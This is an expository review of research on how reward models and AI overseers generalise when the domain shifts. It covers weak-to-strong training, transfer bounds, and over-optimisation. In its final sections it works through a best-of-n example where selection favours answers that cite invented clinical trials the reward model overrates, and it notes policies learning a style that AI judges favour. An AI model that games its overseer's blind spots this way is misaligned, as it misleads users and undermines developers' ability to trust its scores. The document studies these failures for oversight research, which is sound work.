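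Each method's score was its improvement over the perplexity rule, as a share of the accuracy the model reached when trained on the target. Mass Mean Shift averaged 12% and ordinary fine-tuning 4%. A method that matched the accuracy of training on the target in every shift would have scored 48%. Even Mass Mean Shift was close to or below chance on 6 of the 15 shifts. Ordinary fine-tuning generalized worse than Mass Mean Shift even though it was more accurate on familiar data, at 94% compared with 86%.

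The shifts were picked for being difficult, so six failures in 15 isn't a failure rate that a company should expect. They were picked for being difficult for ordinary fine-tuning in particular, which favors every other method in the comparison. Over all the shifts with large surface changes, the two methods tied at 7%, and on the probes Mass Mean Shift led by 14% to 9%.

The starkest result comes from the length datasets, where the preference for short responses reverses in the target. Judging from the published scores, the fine-tuned reward model was right on at most a few percent of target pairs, while Mass Mean Shift was right on about 60%. The reward model kept preferring short responses even when 10% of its training data came from the target. On a probe for pandering, by contrast, 6 target examples out of 650 were enough to change its behaviour completely.

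Ranking these cases by how similar the domains are in subject matter would have put them in the wrong order. Transfer was good between Python and US history, which have almost nothing in common, but failed almost completely between the two length datasets, which consist of the same kind of everyday instructions. The classical bound can't distinguish the two cases either, because it is vacuous for both.

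### From easy problems to hard ones

Oversight of advanced AI will often mean training models on problems people can judge, then relying on those models for problems people can't judge. Two papers from 2024 made this look promising. In *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Easy Training Data for Hard Tasks*, Hase and colleagues found that language models trained on easy questions often did nearly as well on hard ones as models trained on hard questions. In *Easy-to-Hard Generalization*, Sun and colleagues trained reward models on easier mathematics problems and successfully used them to select solutions to harder ones.

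Clymer and colleagues' earlier results were more mixed. They ranked tasks by how many English speakers could evaluate them, which is close to what matters for oversight. Training on easy pattern puzzles gave about 75% accuracy on much harder ones. But on hard programming tasks, a reward model trained on easy ones did slightly worse than the perplexity rule. DIAL's small gain from argument fragments to whole essays also suggests that some harder tasks need criteria that easier ones don't reveal.

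Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking RL Evaluation*, studied difficulty more systematically, though for policies rather than overseers. They divided mathematics problems into five levels and trained a separate copy of a language model on each, rewarding correct final answers. Copies trained on hard problems did well on easy ones, but copies trained on easy problems did poorly on hard ones. All the copies had almost the same average score across the five levels, so the averages alone would not have shown this difference.

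The comparison somewhat exaggerates the gap because Chen and colleagues tested each copy on every level, including the same problems it had trained on. In a separate test with equal numbers of problems from each level, copies trained on the two hardest levels still did best.

A policy's results are indirect evidence about an overseer. A reward model may have an easier task than a policy, because it only has to recognise the better of two attempts at a hard problem, not find the solution. But its failures can have wider effects, because every policy trained with it can learn to give wrong answers.

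### Preference tuning in a new domain

People's preferences about writing are harder to check than mathematics. *An Empirical Study on Preference Tuning Generalization and Diversity Under Domain Shift* followed policies from summaries of Reddit posts to summaries of news articles, and from engineering questions to cooking questions. GPT-5-nano, acting as judge, compared each output with a human-written one. These are the win rates for summaries by Llama 3.1 8B:

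| Training | Reddit posts | News articles |
|---|---|---|
| Reddit preferences, used directly (DPO) | 89.9% | 58.1% |
| Reinforcement learning with a Reddit reward model (GRPO) | 62.6% | 58.8% |
| Reinforcement learning with a Reddit reward model (PPO) | 44.3% | 59.7% |
| Imitation of a larger model's news summaries | 95.7% | 83.4% |

The first three methods range from 44% to 90% in the source and are nearly tied in the target. Every row has the same two domains, so no measure of distance between them could explain why some policies lost more than others. If we also added the source error, as the classical bound does, we would have predicted that DPO would do best on news, where it came last of the three by a small margin.

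Most win rates changed by less than 5 points between engineering and cooking. These small changes may overstate how well the policies adapted. A policy trained on engineers' preferences explained the vegetables under a roasting turkey in terms of fat, smoke and fire risk, and the judge tended to accept such answers as helpful. If cooks want a different kind of answer, this judge would probably not detect the difference.

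The last row of the table uses pseudo-labels, which are labels produced by a model instead of people. A larger model, Llama 3.3 70B, summarised each news article, and its summary was always labelled as better than the human one. The smaller model then learned to imitate these summaries. The test also compares a model's summary with a human one, so the training target and the measure of success were nearly the same. The smaller model also improved on Reddit posts, to 95.7%, without training on any. This looks more like learning a style that AI judges favour than like adapting to news.

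Diversity also fell to about 0.06, compared with 0.30 after ordinary fine-tuning on both domains, on a scale where 0 means that repeated summaries of one article are identical in meaning. Using a tenth of the pseudo-labels worked about as well as using all of them. Pseudo-labels are tempting for a company without experts because no expert has to check the larger model's judgements about the target, but they are also risky because those judgements go unchecked.

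### New agents and new kinds of work

Developers increasingly need to judge what an AI agent does over dozens of steps. *Divergent Paths* (Gill, Gogia and Guzmán, 2026) describes Precog-RM, an overseer trained to predict whether an agent's attempt at a task will succeed. It converts each action and each reply from the environment into an embedding, and a small network learns to place successful and failed attempts at the same task far apart. For a new task, Precog-RM needs a few labelled attempts, typically four successes and four failures, and scores further attempts by which group they are closer to.

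Gill and colleagues measured the probability that a random successful attempt scores higher than a random failed one at the same task, which is pairwise accuracy restricted to success-failure pairs. Their data came from three policies and three benchmarks covering customer service, function calling and medical diagnosis.

Precog-RM transferred well to new policies. When trained on attempts by one policy, it averaged 79.5% accuracy on the others. Training on two policies raised accuracy on the third to 83.5%, close to the 86% it reached on policies it had trained on. The training tasks were the same throughout, so the improvement came from training on attempts by different policies.

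On every unseen benchmark, a network trained on other benchmarks did worse than an identical network with random weights. A network trained on customer service scored 61.9% on medical diagnosis, and adding function calling to the training data raised this only to 62.3%. The random network scored 67.8% with the same labelled attempts. It kept whatever distinctions were present in the original embeddings, while training on other benchmarks apparently discarded some that mattered for the new one. A company could run this comparison with its few labelled attempts before trusting a trained overseer on a new kind of work.

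### Between checkable answers and open conversation

A program can check answers in mathematics but not in most conversation. In *Where and What to Reward?*, Yin, Fu and colleagues (2026) studied how training on one affects performance on the other. They trained copies of the language model Qwen3-4B-Base on 5,000 prompts each, changing only the prompts and the source of the reward. Conversation scores are length-adjusted win rates on the AlpacaEval 2 benchmark, judged by another language model.

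| Training prompts | Reward | Mathematics (MATH500) | Conversation |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 71.6% | 4.3% |
| Mathematics | Answer checker | 79.8% | 29.9% |
| Mathematics | Reward model | 78.8% | 34.3% |
| Questions from many fields | Reward model | 78.6% | 47.8% |
| Half mathematics, half chat | Reward model | 78.6% | 54.0% |
| Chat | Reward model | 79.2% | 61.2% |

The second and third rows are the most relevant to overseers. A reward model trained on human preferences, with no access to the right answers, produced a gain of 7.2 points, compared with 8.2 for the answer checker. The reward model was less reliable on harder olympiad problems, where the policy trained on mathematics gained 0.1 points with it and 2.6 with the checker. But the policy trained on chat gained 4.9 points on those problems with the same reward model, so difficulty alone doesn't explain the weak result.

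These scores don't directly measure the reward model's accuracy in mathematics. Yin and colleagues found that most of the mathematical gain appears after training on only 1,000 prompts, and that the topic of the prompts hardly matters. The base model may already have had the ability, and almost any sensible reward may have been enough to bring it out. Better formatting doesn't explain the gain, since only 1.8% of the base model's answers on MATH500 were correctly reasoned but badly formatted.

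### Guarantees that use target labels

The most precise guarantees for transfer between tasks come from Zhu, Alur and Kang (2026), in *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*. They trained 4-billion-parameter policies on mathematics, programming, general knowledge and database queries, and calculated a lower bound on accuracy for each. These bounds also apply to policies rather than overseers, and a program can check the policies' answers.

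For new problems from the training domain, the bound is the measured accuracy minus a penalty that grows roughly as √(C/m), where m is the number of training problems and C is the number of bits needed to describe what training changed. Ordinary fine-tuning changes a network in ways that take so many bits to describe that the bound becomes vacuous. Zhu and colleagues therefore trained a large set of added weights first, then trained a copy with only 3,984 adjustable numbers, each rounded to one of five values, to imitate the result. For mathematics, describing the change took 7,726 bits. With 456,285 training problems, the main penalty is about 8 percentage points. The final bounds were within 6 to 11 points of the policies' accuracy.

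For a different domain, the bound is simpler. If the policy is fixed before anyone tests it on m target problems, with n answers to each, then with probability at least 1 − δ

true accuracy ≥ measured accuracy − (1 + 1/√n) √(ln(2/δ) / 2m).

The penalty is 2.4 points with 4,096 problems, 64 answers per problem and 95% confidence. All twelve combinations of a source and a different target gave non-vacuous bounds, and nine were above the untrained policy's accuracy.

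The source affects the formula only through the accuracy it produces in the target, which Zhu and colleagues measured with labels. The guarantee is therefore a test result with a margin of error. Because the formula doesn't compare the two domains, the guarantee would be equally valid if they had nothing in common. A developer can get the same kind of guarantee for a reward model, but only with expert labels from the target.

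### When one direction works better than the other

Training on chat helped with mathematics more than training on mathematics helped with chat, and training a policy on hard problems prepared it for easy ones better than the reverse. A symmetric distance can't explain such results by itself, because it is the same in both directions. The joint error λ, which adds the errors in both domains, is also symmetric. The classical theorem therefore puts the same limit, half the divergence plus λ, on the rise in error in each direction.

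Unequal transfer is consistent with the theorem, because the bound only has to be large enough for the direction in which error rises more. But the theorem cannot identify the better direction. Suppose domain A is half easy and half hard problems, and domain B is all easy. Half the divergence between them is 0.5 in both directions. A reward model with 5% error on A can have at most 10% error on B, even if all its mistakes are on easy problems. A reward model with 5% error on B can have as much as 52.5% error on A, because its training never constrained its answers to hard problems.

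Some measures in domain adaptation theory treat transfer from domain A to domain B differently from transfer from B to A. Importance weights can be finite when A is the source and B the target but not when the roles are reversed, and expansion also depends on which domain is the source. Separate benchmarks rarely overlap, however, so importance weights usually give no guarantee in either direction.

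Before blaming the distance, one has to allow for source error and for how hard each target is. Precog-RM provides three pairs of benchmarks with results in both directions:

| Source → target | Source accuracy | Target accuracy | Rise in error | Shortfall against training on the target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Customer service → function calling | 92.3% | 74.5% | 17.8 points | 13.4 points |
| Function calling → customer service | 87.9% | 76.3% | 11.6 points | 16.0 points |
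| Customer service → diagnosis | 92.3% | 61.9% | 30.4 points | 17.4 points |
| Diagnosis → customer service | 79.3% | 79.6% | −0.3 points | 12.7 points |
| Function calling → diagnosis | 87.9% | 61.7% | 26.2 points | 17.6 points |
| Diagnosis → function calling | 79.3% | 77.7% | 1.6 points | 10.2 points |

The error rises by 30 points in transfer from customer service to diagnosis, but does not rise in the other direction. Most of this difference arises because diagnosis is hard for any overseer to predict. When Gill and colleagues had the policies repeat their final diagnosis from an unchanged interview, the repeats disagreed substantially for 17% to 34% of attempts. This noise raises the error when diagnosis is the target, but when diagnosis is the source, the source error already includes it.

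The last column removes most of this effect by comparing each result with the result of an overseer trained on the target. The differences between directions shrink to 3 to 7 points, and for customer service and function calling the better direction switches. Each policy had only 13 or 14 diagnosis tasks in the test set, so differences of this size could be due to chance. These pairs are therefore weak evidence against a symmetric distance, although the raw accuracies make the evidence look strong.

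The experiments by Yin and colleagues are a better case. With the same reward model throughout, chat prompts improved performance on MATH500 as much as mathematics prompts did, but mathematics prompts produced only 53% of the gain in conversation that chat prompts did. Both comparisons already account for the difficulty of the target, and the distance between the two sets of prompts is the same in both directions. Coverage probably explains the difference, as in the example of easy and hard problems. The chat prompts come from many fields, while competition mathematics includes little that resembles a request for advice.

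Zhu and colleagues also found that transfer was markedly asymmetric. Training on mathematics improved results in all three other domains, by as much as 25.9 points in general knowledge, while training on database queries left the bound for mathematics 4 points below the untrained policy's accuracy. That bound includes a 2.4-point penalty, so the actual loss was under 2 points. A shared answer format can matter more than similarity of subject, and it may explain part of the large gain in general knowledge. Mathematics training rewards putting the answer in a marked box, and the general-knowledge test accepts only boxed answers.

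### Whether embedding distance forecasts the loss

The clearest support for distance comes from another experiment by Chen and colleagues. They computed embeddings for 44,785 problems from four benchmarks, most of them mathematical, and trained policies on 2,000 problems close to the centre of one cluster. They then sorted other problems into five groups by distance from that centre and measured how much training had changed accuracy:

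| Policy | Nearest | 2nd | 3rd | 4th | Farthest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | +2.25 | +1.25 | 0.00 | −1.00 | −3.75 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | +7.25 | +6.50 | +5.00 | +1.25 | −2.50 |

The values in both rows fall steadily with distance. Five values in random order would have a 1 in 120 chance of appearing in this order, but the two policies faced the same problems, so the rows aren't independent evidence. Each group has 80 problems, so the loss in the farthest group is two or three problems. The groups probably also differ in subject, since one of the benchmarks consists of healthcare questions.

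Distance therefore predicted the order of the groups well but not the size of the loss. At the third distance, the smaller policy had gained nothing and the larger one had gained 5 points. To estimate the loss from distance, a developer would need labelled results at several distances for the particular model, and would have to assume that the trend continues into the unlabelled domain. Rammouz and colleagues' label-free rankings had a similar limitation, and their quality also varied between datasets.

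Small changes to a problem can reduce accuracy far more than a large embedding distance does. Chen and colleagues replaced a mathematical rule in some problems with an invented one, for instance by changing the order of operations, and asked policies to apply it. Accuracy fell from 74.8% to 41.2% for the larger policy and from 64.2% to 36.0% for the smaller one. In one case, the larger policy used the ordinary rule instead of the new one. They don't give the untrained policies' scores on the altered problems, so the policies may have failed on them before training too. Either way, an embedding that mainly captures a problem's topic would place the altered version close to the original.

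Embedding distance could help the company find pharmacists' questions that are unlike anything its consumers ask, and send those to an expert first. It would be much less likely to flag an ordinary question about a painkiller that mentions the patient's kidney disease in one line.

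## Evidence from weak-to-strong training when the domain changes

In weak-to-strong training, a student can make errors because its teacher's labels are poor or because the domain has changed. Burns and colleagues, who introduced the method in 2023, studied only the effect of poor labels, since they took the teacher's training data, the student's training data and the test data from the same distribution.

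"Weak-to-Strong Generalization" tested strong "student" models trained on labels from a weaker "teacher" model, using 22 language benchmarks, chess puzzles and the comparisons OpenAI used to train ChatGPT's reward models. On the language benchmarks, students recovered more than 20% of the gap between the teacher's performance and that of the strong model trained on correct labels, even when the teacher was very weak. The largest students often recovered over half. In reward modelling, students usually recovered about 10% of the gap and almost never more than 20%.

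Students fell short partly because they learned their teachers' mistakes. When the teacher was much smaller than the student, the student's accuracy on the reward-modelling comparisons often rose early in training and then fell before it had seen the whole dataset once. Stopping at peak accuracy would have added about 5 points to the PGR, but finding that peak requires true labels. First training the student to predict the text of both good and bad responses added another 10 to 20 points. On the language benchmarks, an extra loss that favours confident predictions by the student raised the median PGR from about 25% to nearly 80% for the smallest teacher and largest student. Burns and colleagues left open why reward modelling was so much harder and whether a student's error could be estimated without labels.

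### Two places where a shift can enter

The teacher may have to label data unlike the data it learned from, as would happen if the company's consumer annotators judged translated questions from pharmacists. The student then trains on inputs from the right domain, but with bad labels.

Alternatively, the teacher labels data from a familiar domain and the student is used in a different one, as when a student trained on English consumer comparisons scores responses in Kazakh. The teacher's labels may be fairly good, but they are for different inputs from those the student has to score. The main experiments test the two problems separately.

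### A teacher on unfamiliar data

Jeon, Sobotka and colleagues (2025), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization under Distribution Shifts*, used ImageNet-C, a collection of photographs with 19 artificial corruptions such as fog, blur and noise. The teacher was AlexNet, a small and old image classifier trained on clean photographs. It labelled corrupted photographs, and a stronger network trained on those labels and then faced new photographs with the same corruption. These are some of the results:

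| Photographs | Teacher's accuracy | Ceiling | PGR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 56.3% | 64.0% | 74% |
| Saturated colours | 45.7% | 59.7% | 44% |
| JPEG compression | 37.7% | 53.0% | 10% |
| Fog | 13.9% | 47.3% | 2% |
| Impulse noise | 4.2% | 37.1% | −2% |
| Glass blur | 10.7% | 30.9% | −9% |

In this version of the experiment, students did worse than their teacher on 6 of the 19 corruptions. In a second version, with AlexNet's final layer retrained, they did worse on 14. Averaging the results of the two versions gives 11, the number Jeon and colleagues report. The losses were small, under 2 points of accuracy even for glass blur. More importantly, students recovered almost nothing on most corruptions, although the ceiling shows they could have learned a good deal from true labels.

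A student can learn little from a teacher that is right 4% of the time. Across the 19 corruptions, the teacher's accuracy and PGR have a rank correlation of about 0.83 in the version shown. For this kind of shift, predicting the student's success therefore largely means predicting the teacher's accuracy in the new domain, which is an ordinary domain adaptation problem. There are exceptions. AlexNet was equally accurate on frost and glass blur, but the PGR was −2% for one and −9% for the other.

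The teacher's domain can also change less visibly, when a minority group's share of the data changes. In *Does Weak-to-strong Generalization Happen under Spurious Correlations?*, Liu, Dong and Lei (2025) analyse data with such a group, for example photographs of cows in deserts rather than pastures. In their regression model, the weak teacher mixes up the animal and the background more than the student does. If the minority's share is the same in the teacher's training data and the data it labels, the student always beats the teacher, given enough examples. If the shares differ, the student can fail to do so even with unlimited examples, and its advantage tends to shrink as the difference grows in either direction.

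In this model, the right answer never depends on the background, so covariate shift is enough to cause the failure. The company could check for such a shift without preference labels by comparing the share of expert questions in the teacher's training data with the share in the data it is about to label. But it would have to know in advance that expertise is the grouping that matters.

### Weighting several teachers

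Jeon and colleagues found that copies of a teacher trained from different random starts were within about 2 points of each other on familiar data but varied much more on unfamiliar data. For photographs from wildlife cameras in new locations, the standard deviation of their accuracy was 6.6 points. Their method, RAVEN, tries to find out which copies to trust without using true labels:

1. Several teachers, usually three, label the new data with probabilities.
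2. The student trains at first only on examples where all the teachers agree, with equal weight on each teacher.
3. The student then trains on all the examples, using a weighted average of the teachers' labels.
4. After each batch, the method shifts weight towards the teachers whose labels best match the student's current predictions.

Suppose the student gives response A an 80% chance of being better, while one teacher gives it 90% and another gives it 10%. The mismatch, measured by cross-entropy, is 0.36 for the first teacher and 1.47 for the second, so the first gains weight. The student usually ended up giving the most weight to the most accurate teacher.

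Jeon and colleagues explain this by assuming that the teachers' average resembles the best teacher, so a student trained on the average will too. If two of three teachers prefer reassuring answers to complete ones, that assumption fails, and the method will favor the mistaken majority. The method also missed the best teacher more often when the teachers' accuracy varied more, which is when the choice matters more. On the wildlife photographs, the standard deviation of the teachers' accuracy was 9.8 points in the runs where the method missed the best teacher and 7.1 in the runs where it found the best teacher.

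The first four rows of the table show accuracy. The last two show how often GPT-4o preferred a policy's responses after preference training to its responses before that training.

| New domain | Weak model | Student of one teacher | Equal weights | RAVEN | True labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Photographs (average of three datasets) | 45.6% | 46.8% | 49.7% | 52.0% | 84.1% |
| Amazon reviews by new reviewers, Llama 8B | 68.2% | 68.6% | 68.5% | 71.1% | 72.2% |
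| The same, Qwen 14B | 66.3% | 71.0% | 70.5% | 71.3% | 75.7% |
| US medical exam after an Indian one, Meditron 70B | 25.7% | 27.6% | 26.1% | 27.7% | 36.4% |
| Harmlessness after helpfulness | 59.8% | 61.4% | 62.7% | 64.0% | 67.0% |
| Human-like conversation after summaries | 57.5% | 67.9% | 68.1% | 70.4% | 83.0% |

RAVEN scored highest in every row, but often by a small margin. The claimed improvement of over 30% is relative: on the photographs, for example, PGR rose from 10% with equal weights to 16% with RAVEN. If the medical questions had four options, the medical teacher was barely better than guessing, and weighting three such teachers could hardly help. The harmlessness test used 1,000 prompts, so each win rate has a standard error of about 1.5 percentage points.

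The gain of over 2 points with Llama on the reviews is harder to explain. The teachers' accuracy there varied by less than 0.1 points between runs, so finding the best teacher cannot account for it. Starting with the examples on which the teachers agree may have helped more than the weights did.

### A student in a new domain

*When In-Distribution Gains Fail* (Le, Cao and colleagues, 2026) tests weak-to-strong training of reward models outside the training domain. It uses three datasets about helpfulness (HelpSteer3, Anthropic Helpful and UltraFeedback) and three about harmlessness (Anthropic Harmless, PKU-SafeRLHF and RAIL). For each dataset, the researchers trained a small teacher on half of the data with true labels, had it label the other half, and trained a student with 8 billion parameters on the teacher's labels. They did this with Llama models and again with Qwen models, which produced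 12 students. They then tested each student on the other two datasets in its category, for a total of 24 transfers.

They report the student's gain over its teacher on the source and on the target, and a net score that subtracts any loss on the source from the gain on the target. One student gained 10 points on the target but lost 16 on the source, for a net score of about −6.

A student's gain over its teacher on the source domain was a poor predictor of its gain on the target domain. With ordinary weak-to-strong training, one Llama student beat its teacher by 3.1 points on its source, Anthropic Harmless, but only tied with it on the target, RAIL. Another beat its teacher by 1.7 points on UltraFeedback but by only 0.6 on Anthropic Helpful. With the confidence loss that had worked well on language benchmarks, a Qwen student gained 1.2 points on PKU-SafeRLHF and lost 0.4 on Anthropic Harmless,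 though a difference that small could be noise. Across the 24 transfers with ordinary training, gains on the source and target have a correlation of about 0.28. The correlation nearly disappears without one Qwen student, which lost 3 points on its source and gained nothing on its target.

Still, the accuracies are less discouraging than the paper's title. The ordinary students beat their teachers in 22 of the 24 transfers, and their average gain was larger on new datasets (2.4 points) than on the source (1.2 points). The bigger problem was the teachers' poor accuracy. The Llama teacher trained on HelpSteer3 was right on 74% of pairs there but only 53% in Anthropic Helpful. Its student was 1.5 points more accurate, still close to the 50% expected from guessing.

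Le and colleagues also compared the students with strong models trained on the target's true labels. The ordinary students fell short of these models by 6.4 points on average. Strong models trained on the source's true labels fell short by 5.2, so about four-fifths of the students' shortfall would have remained even if the teacher had labeled the source perfectly.

### Why PGR misleads here

Only about a quarter of the 48 PGR values that Le and colleagues report for the source datasets lie between 0% and 100%, which *Discrepancies are Virtue*, a theoretical paper on weak-to-strong training, describes as the usual range. The highest is 4,200%, for a Qwen student trained on PKU-SafeRLHF with SEAM, a method in which the strong model writes reasons for and against each label and the weak model makes the final choice.

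Performance gap recovered (PGR), which *Discrepancies are Virtue* (2025) writes in terms of errors, divides the student's gain over its teacher by the gap between the teacher and the ceiling, a strong model trained on true labels. On a test set of 1,222 pairs, the teacher was right on 87.97% and the ceiling model on 88.05%, a difference of one pair. The SEAM student reached 91.33%, so its PGR was 3.36 / 0.08 = 42. The PGR would have halved if the ceiling model had gotten one more pair right, and would have been undefined if it had gotten one fewer. On Anthropic Harmless, the same student scored 8.5 points below its teacher.

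PGR can have the wrong sign. On Anthropic Helpful, the Qwen teacher trained on HelpSteer3 was right 59.4% of the time, while the strong model trained on HelpSteer3's true labels was right only 58.4% of the time. With that strong model as the ceiling, one student in the study, at 56.8%, would have a PGR of about +250%, and another, at 67.6%, would have a PGR of about −800%.

### Keeping the student close to its pretrained features

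Le and colleagues suspected that training on one dataset pulls a student's internal features towards that dataset's quirks. Their remedy, representation anchoring, keeps a frozen copy of the pretrained model and penalises the student for drifting away from it:

loss = weak preference loss + w × (average squared distance between the two models' features).

The distance covers only the responses, in the final layer, and w is 0.0001. Anchoring raised the average gain over the teacher on new datasets from 2.4 to 3.4 points. It also outperformed several simpler ways of limiting what the student learns. The table shows gains over the teacher, in points, for Llama students trained on HelpSteer3.

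| Training | HelpSteer3 | Anthropic Helpful | UltraFeedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 1.7 | 1.5 | 4.8 |
| Stopping early, judged on the source | 2.5 | 3.8 | 6.3 |
| Keeping the weights close to the original | 2.7 | 4.2 | 9.0 |
| Anchoring the features | 3.6 | 8.2 | 7.9 |

The features drifted least from the original with w at 0.01, but accuracy was lower on all three datasets.

In about a quarter of the 24 transfers, anchored students did worse than ordinary ones. For example, anchoring lowered the Llama student's accuracy from 68.9% to 66.3% in the transfer from Anthropic Helpful to HelpSteer3. The clearest failure was the Qwen student trained on HelpSteer3, whose accuracy on Anthropic Helpful fell from 59.4% to 56.8% with anchoring. Changing the anchoring strength or the layer did not fix this.

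The student that reached 67.6% on that transfer used SEAM and had learned HelpSteer3 badly, scoring 64% on it compared with its teacher's 76%. The Llama models show a similar pattern. Learning HelpSteer3 well may therefore make a model worse at judging Anthropic Helpful, in which case preserving the model's features would not be enough.

### Which term of the bound each failure belongs to

When the teacher labels unfamiliar data, the student trains and works on the same inputs, so there is no divergence between its own two domains. The triangle inequality gives

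ε_T(student) ≤ ε_T(student, teacher) + ε_T(teacher),

and the classical bound limits the last term by the teacher's source error plus ½ d(S, T) + λ. Adding fog to a photograph doesn't change what it shows, so the failures on ImageNet-C involve no concept shift. They belong to the divergence, and to λ where the corruption makes photographs unrecognisable. But this limit on the student's error is never lower than the limit on the teacher's. It could not have separated the 11 corruptions where students fell behind from the 8 where they improved.

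When a student changes domain, λ alone makes the bound vacuous. Llama models trained on true labels and tested on the same dataset misjudged 21% of pairs in HelpSteer3 and 27% in Anthropic Helpful. If that is about the best such a model can do, λ is at least 0.48. Adding the ordinary student's source error of 24% gives a bound of at least 72%, before adding any divergence. That student's true error was 46%.

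Much of that λ is probably disagreement among annotators, but some may be concept shift, because the two datasets also have different labelling rules. Training a single model on true labels from both datasets would help separate these causes. If it were about as accurate on each dataset as a model trained on that dataset alone, the labelling rules would be compatible, and the failure would be due mainly to the divergence.

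### Warning signs that need no true labels

Disagreement among teachers is a natural sign that the domain is unfamiliar to them. If the accuracies of two teachers differ by 10 points, the teachers must disagree on at least 10% of examples, which a developer can count. Agreement is less informative. Suppose three teachers are each right on 70% of pairs. If their errors are independent, they agree unanimously on 37% of pairs and are right on 93% of those. If they all make the same errors, they agree on every pair and are right on 70%. In this example, unanimous labels are less accurate when there are more of them, so a developer would be wrong to trust them more because they are common.

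The student's disagreement with its teacher is also easy to measure. Xu, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Bregman Bias-Variance Decomposition*, prove that the expected misfit between the two characterises the gap between their errors, and that the student is more likely to come out ahead when it approximates the average of the teacher's possible predictions. For pairwise judgements, exactly one of them is right whenever they disagree. If they disagree on a share D of pairs and the student is right on a share p of those,

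student's gain in accuracy = D(2p − 1).

If the student and its supervisor disagree on 20% of pairs, the student gains 4 points over the supervisor when it is right in 60% of those disagreements and loses 4 when it is right in 40%. The disagreement rate therefore limits the size of the change but doesn't show whether it is a gain or a loss. Experts could determine that by labelling only pairs on which the two disagree, and 100 such labels would be enough to estimate how often the student is right in those cases to within about 10 points.

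*Representations Shape Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Xue, Li and Mirzasoleiman, 2025) derives a more ambitious label-free measure. It compares the main directions in the two models' internal features to estimate how much of what the student can learn lies outside what the teacher can represent. The teacher's errors in that region are the ones that limit the student's performance. The measure correlated strongly with students' performance in experiments with 52 language models, but the teacher and student used data from the same distribution, so the experiments don't show whether it can predict performance under either kind of shift.

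Comparing response lengths would have identified the worst transfers among the helpfulness datasets. Preferred responses average 389 tokens in HelpSteer3, 275 in UltraFeedback and 56 in Anthropic Helpful. Strong models trained on true labels scored about 12 points lower than models trained on the target dataset when transferred between HelpSteer3 and Anthropic Helpful, and 6 to 7 points lower for the other two pairs.

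The results on the harmlessness datasets are hard to explain with any symmetric distance, because they depend on the direction of transfer. A Llama model trained on PKU-SafeRLHF's true labels did 10 points worse on RAIL than one trained on RAIL. But the model trained on RAIL did 7 points better on PKU-SafeRLHF than the one trained on PKU-SafeRLHF. The Qwen models show the same reversal.

### Whether expansion explains anchoring

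The expansion theory of Lang and colleagues could explain why anchoring helps. In this theory, a student corrects its teacher's mistakes if it labels neighbouring cases alike, and pretrained features may keep such neighbours close together. Le and colleagues have some evidence that anchoring preserves useful features. They froze the features of Llama students trained on HelpSteer3 and trained a linear classifier on them with true labels. The classifier was right on 60% of Anthropic Helpful pairs with anchored features and 55% with ordinary ones.

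The theory also fits the finding that moderate anchoring works best, since the bound requires a student that is robust and still follows its teacher fairly closely. But it would have fitted other results equally well. Le and colleagues measured neither expansion nor robustness, and without those measurements the theory could not have predicted the best anchoring strength or which transfers would fail. Xue and colleagues object more generally that the expansion account attributes all correction to the student not fitting the teacher's mistakes, whereas a large network can fit wrong labels in training and still be right on new cases.

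Expansion explains how a student corrects its teacher's mistakes, but most of the loss in these transfers would have occurred even with true labels. Anchoring may simply prevent fine-tuning from damaging features that any reward model needs in a new domain. Anchoring a model trained on true labels would test this, because that model has no teacher mistakes to correct. If expansion is the better explanation, anchored students should also reverse their choices less often when the responses are paraphrased, and the largest reductions in reversals should accompany the largest gains from anchoring.

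## When training against the overseer changes the target domain

In the cases so far, the target domain stays fixed while someone tries to estimate the overseer's error in it. Pharmacists ask the same questions however well the reward model judges the answers. But when a policy is being trained, its own responses are the target domain, and every update makes high-scoring responses more common. Some of these responses score highly because they are good, and others because the reward model overrates them. Training rewards both equally, so it shifts the target domain towards overrated responses. If training continues too long, the score keeps rising while the true quality stalls or falls, which researchers call over-optimisation.

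### Choosing the best of n responses

Best-of-n sampling, where the reward model picks the highest-scoring of n responses, is the simplest case to work out. A response y can win only if it is among the n. Each draw produces it with probability π(y), so the chance that it appears at all is at most n times π(y), and

P(y is chosen) ≤ n × π(y).

The same limit applies to any group of responses. If the reward model badly overrates a share e of the original responses, their share after selection is at most n × e. The chance that at least one of them is among the n samples is 1 − (1 − e)ⁿ. With e = 1% and n = 100, this chance is 63%. If the overrated responses outscore all the others, one of them is selected whenever any appear.

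Suppose that 1% of the assistant's answers about drug interactions cite an invented clinical trial. These answers are worthless to a pharmacist, so their true reward is 0, but the reward model gives them the top score of 1. Another 10% are good answers worth 0.9, and the remaining 89% are ordinary answers worth 0.5. The reward model scores both of these groups correctly.

| n | Winner cites an invented trial | Average score of winner | Average true reward |
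|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 0.55 | 0.54 |
| 15 | 14% | 0.84 | 0.70 |
| 100 | 63% | 0.96 | 0.33 |
| 1,000 | over 99.9% | 1.00 | 0.00 |

True reward peaks around n = 15 and by n = 100 is lower than with no selection, but a developer who watched only the scores would see steady improvement.

The example also shows that expert labels reveal errors faster when experts label the winners instead of randomly chosen answers. To have a 95% chance of finding at least one invented trial, a pharmacist would have to read about 300 randomly chosen answers, but only three of the winners at n = 100.

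### Low error and high regret

The regret of a policy is the true reward it loses compared with some better policy. In the example, the reward model's mean squared error on the original answers is only 0.01, yet selecting the best of 1,000 loses nearly all the true reward. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama, 2025) cites *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions* (Fluri and colleagues, 2025) as showing that a reward model with a small training error can still lead to a policy with large regret once the distribution shifts. The training error is an average over the original responses, so a rare response has little effect on it, but an optimised policy may produce only that response.

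The maximum regret depends on coverage, meaning how well the original responses represent those of another policy. A response's importance weight w is its probability under the other policy divided by its probability under the original one. The coverage coefficient C is the average of w² over the original responses. It is 1 if the two policies are identical, and large if the other policy often gives responses that are rare under the original one.

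Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, proved that good coverage is unavoidable. If the reward model's root mean squared error is ε, then for every selection method there are cases where the regret is at least ¼ε√C, with C measured for the better policy. For best-of-n with rewards between 0 and 1, they also proved an upper bound. Ignoring constant factors, it is

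regret ≲ C × ln(1/ε) / n + ε√n.

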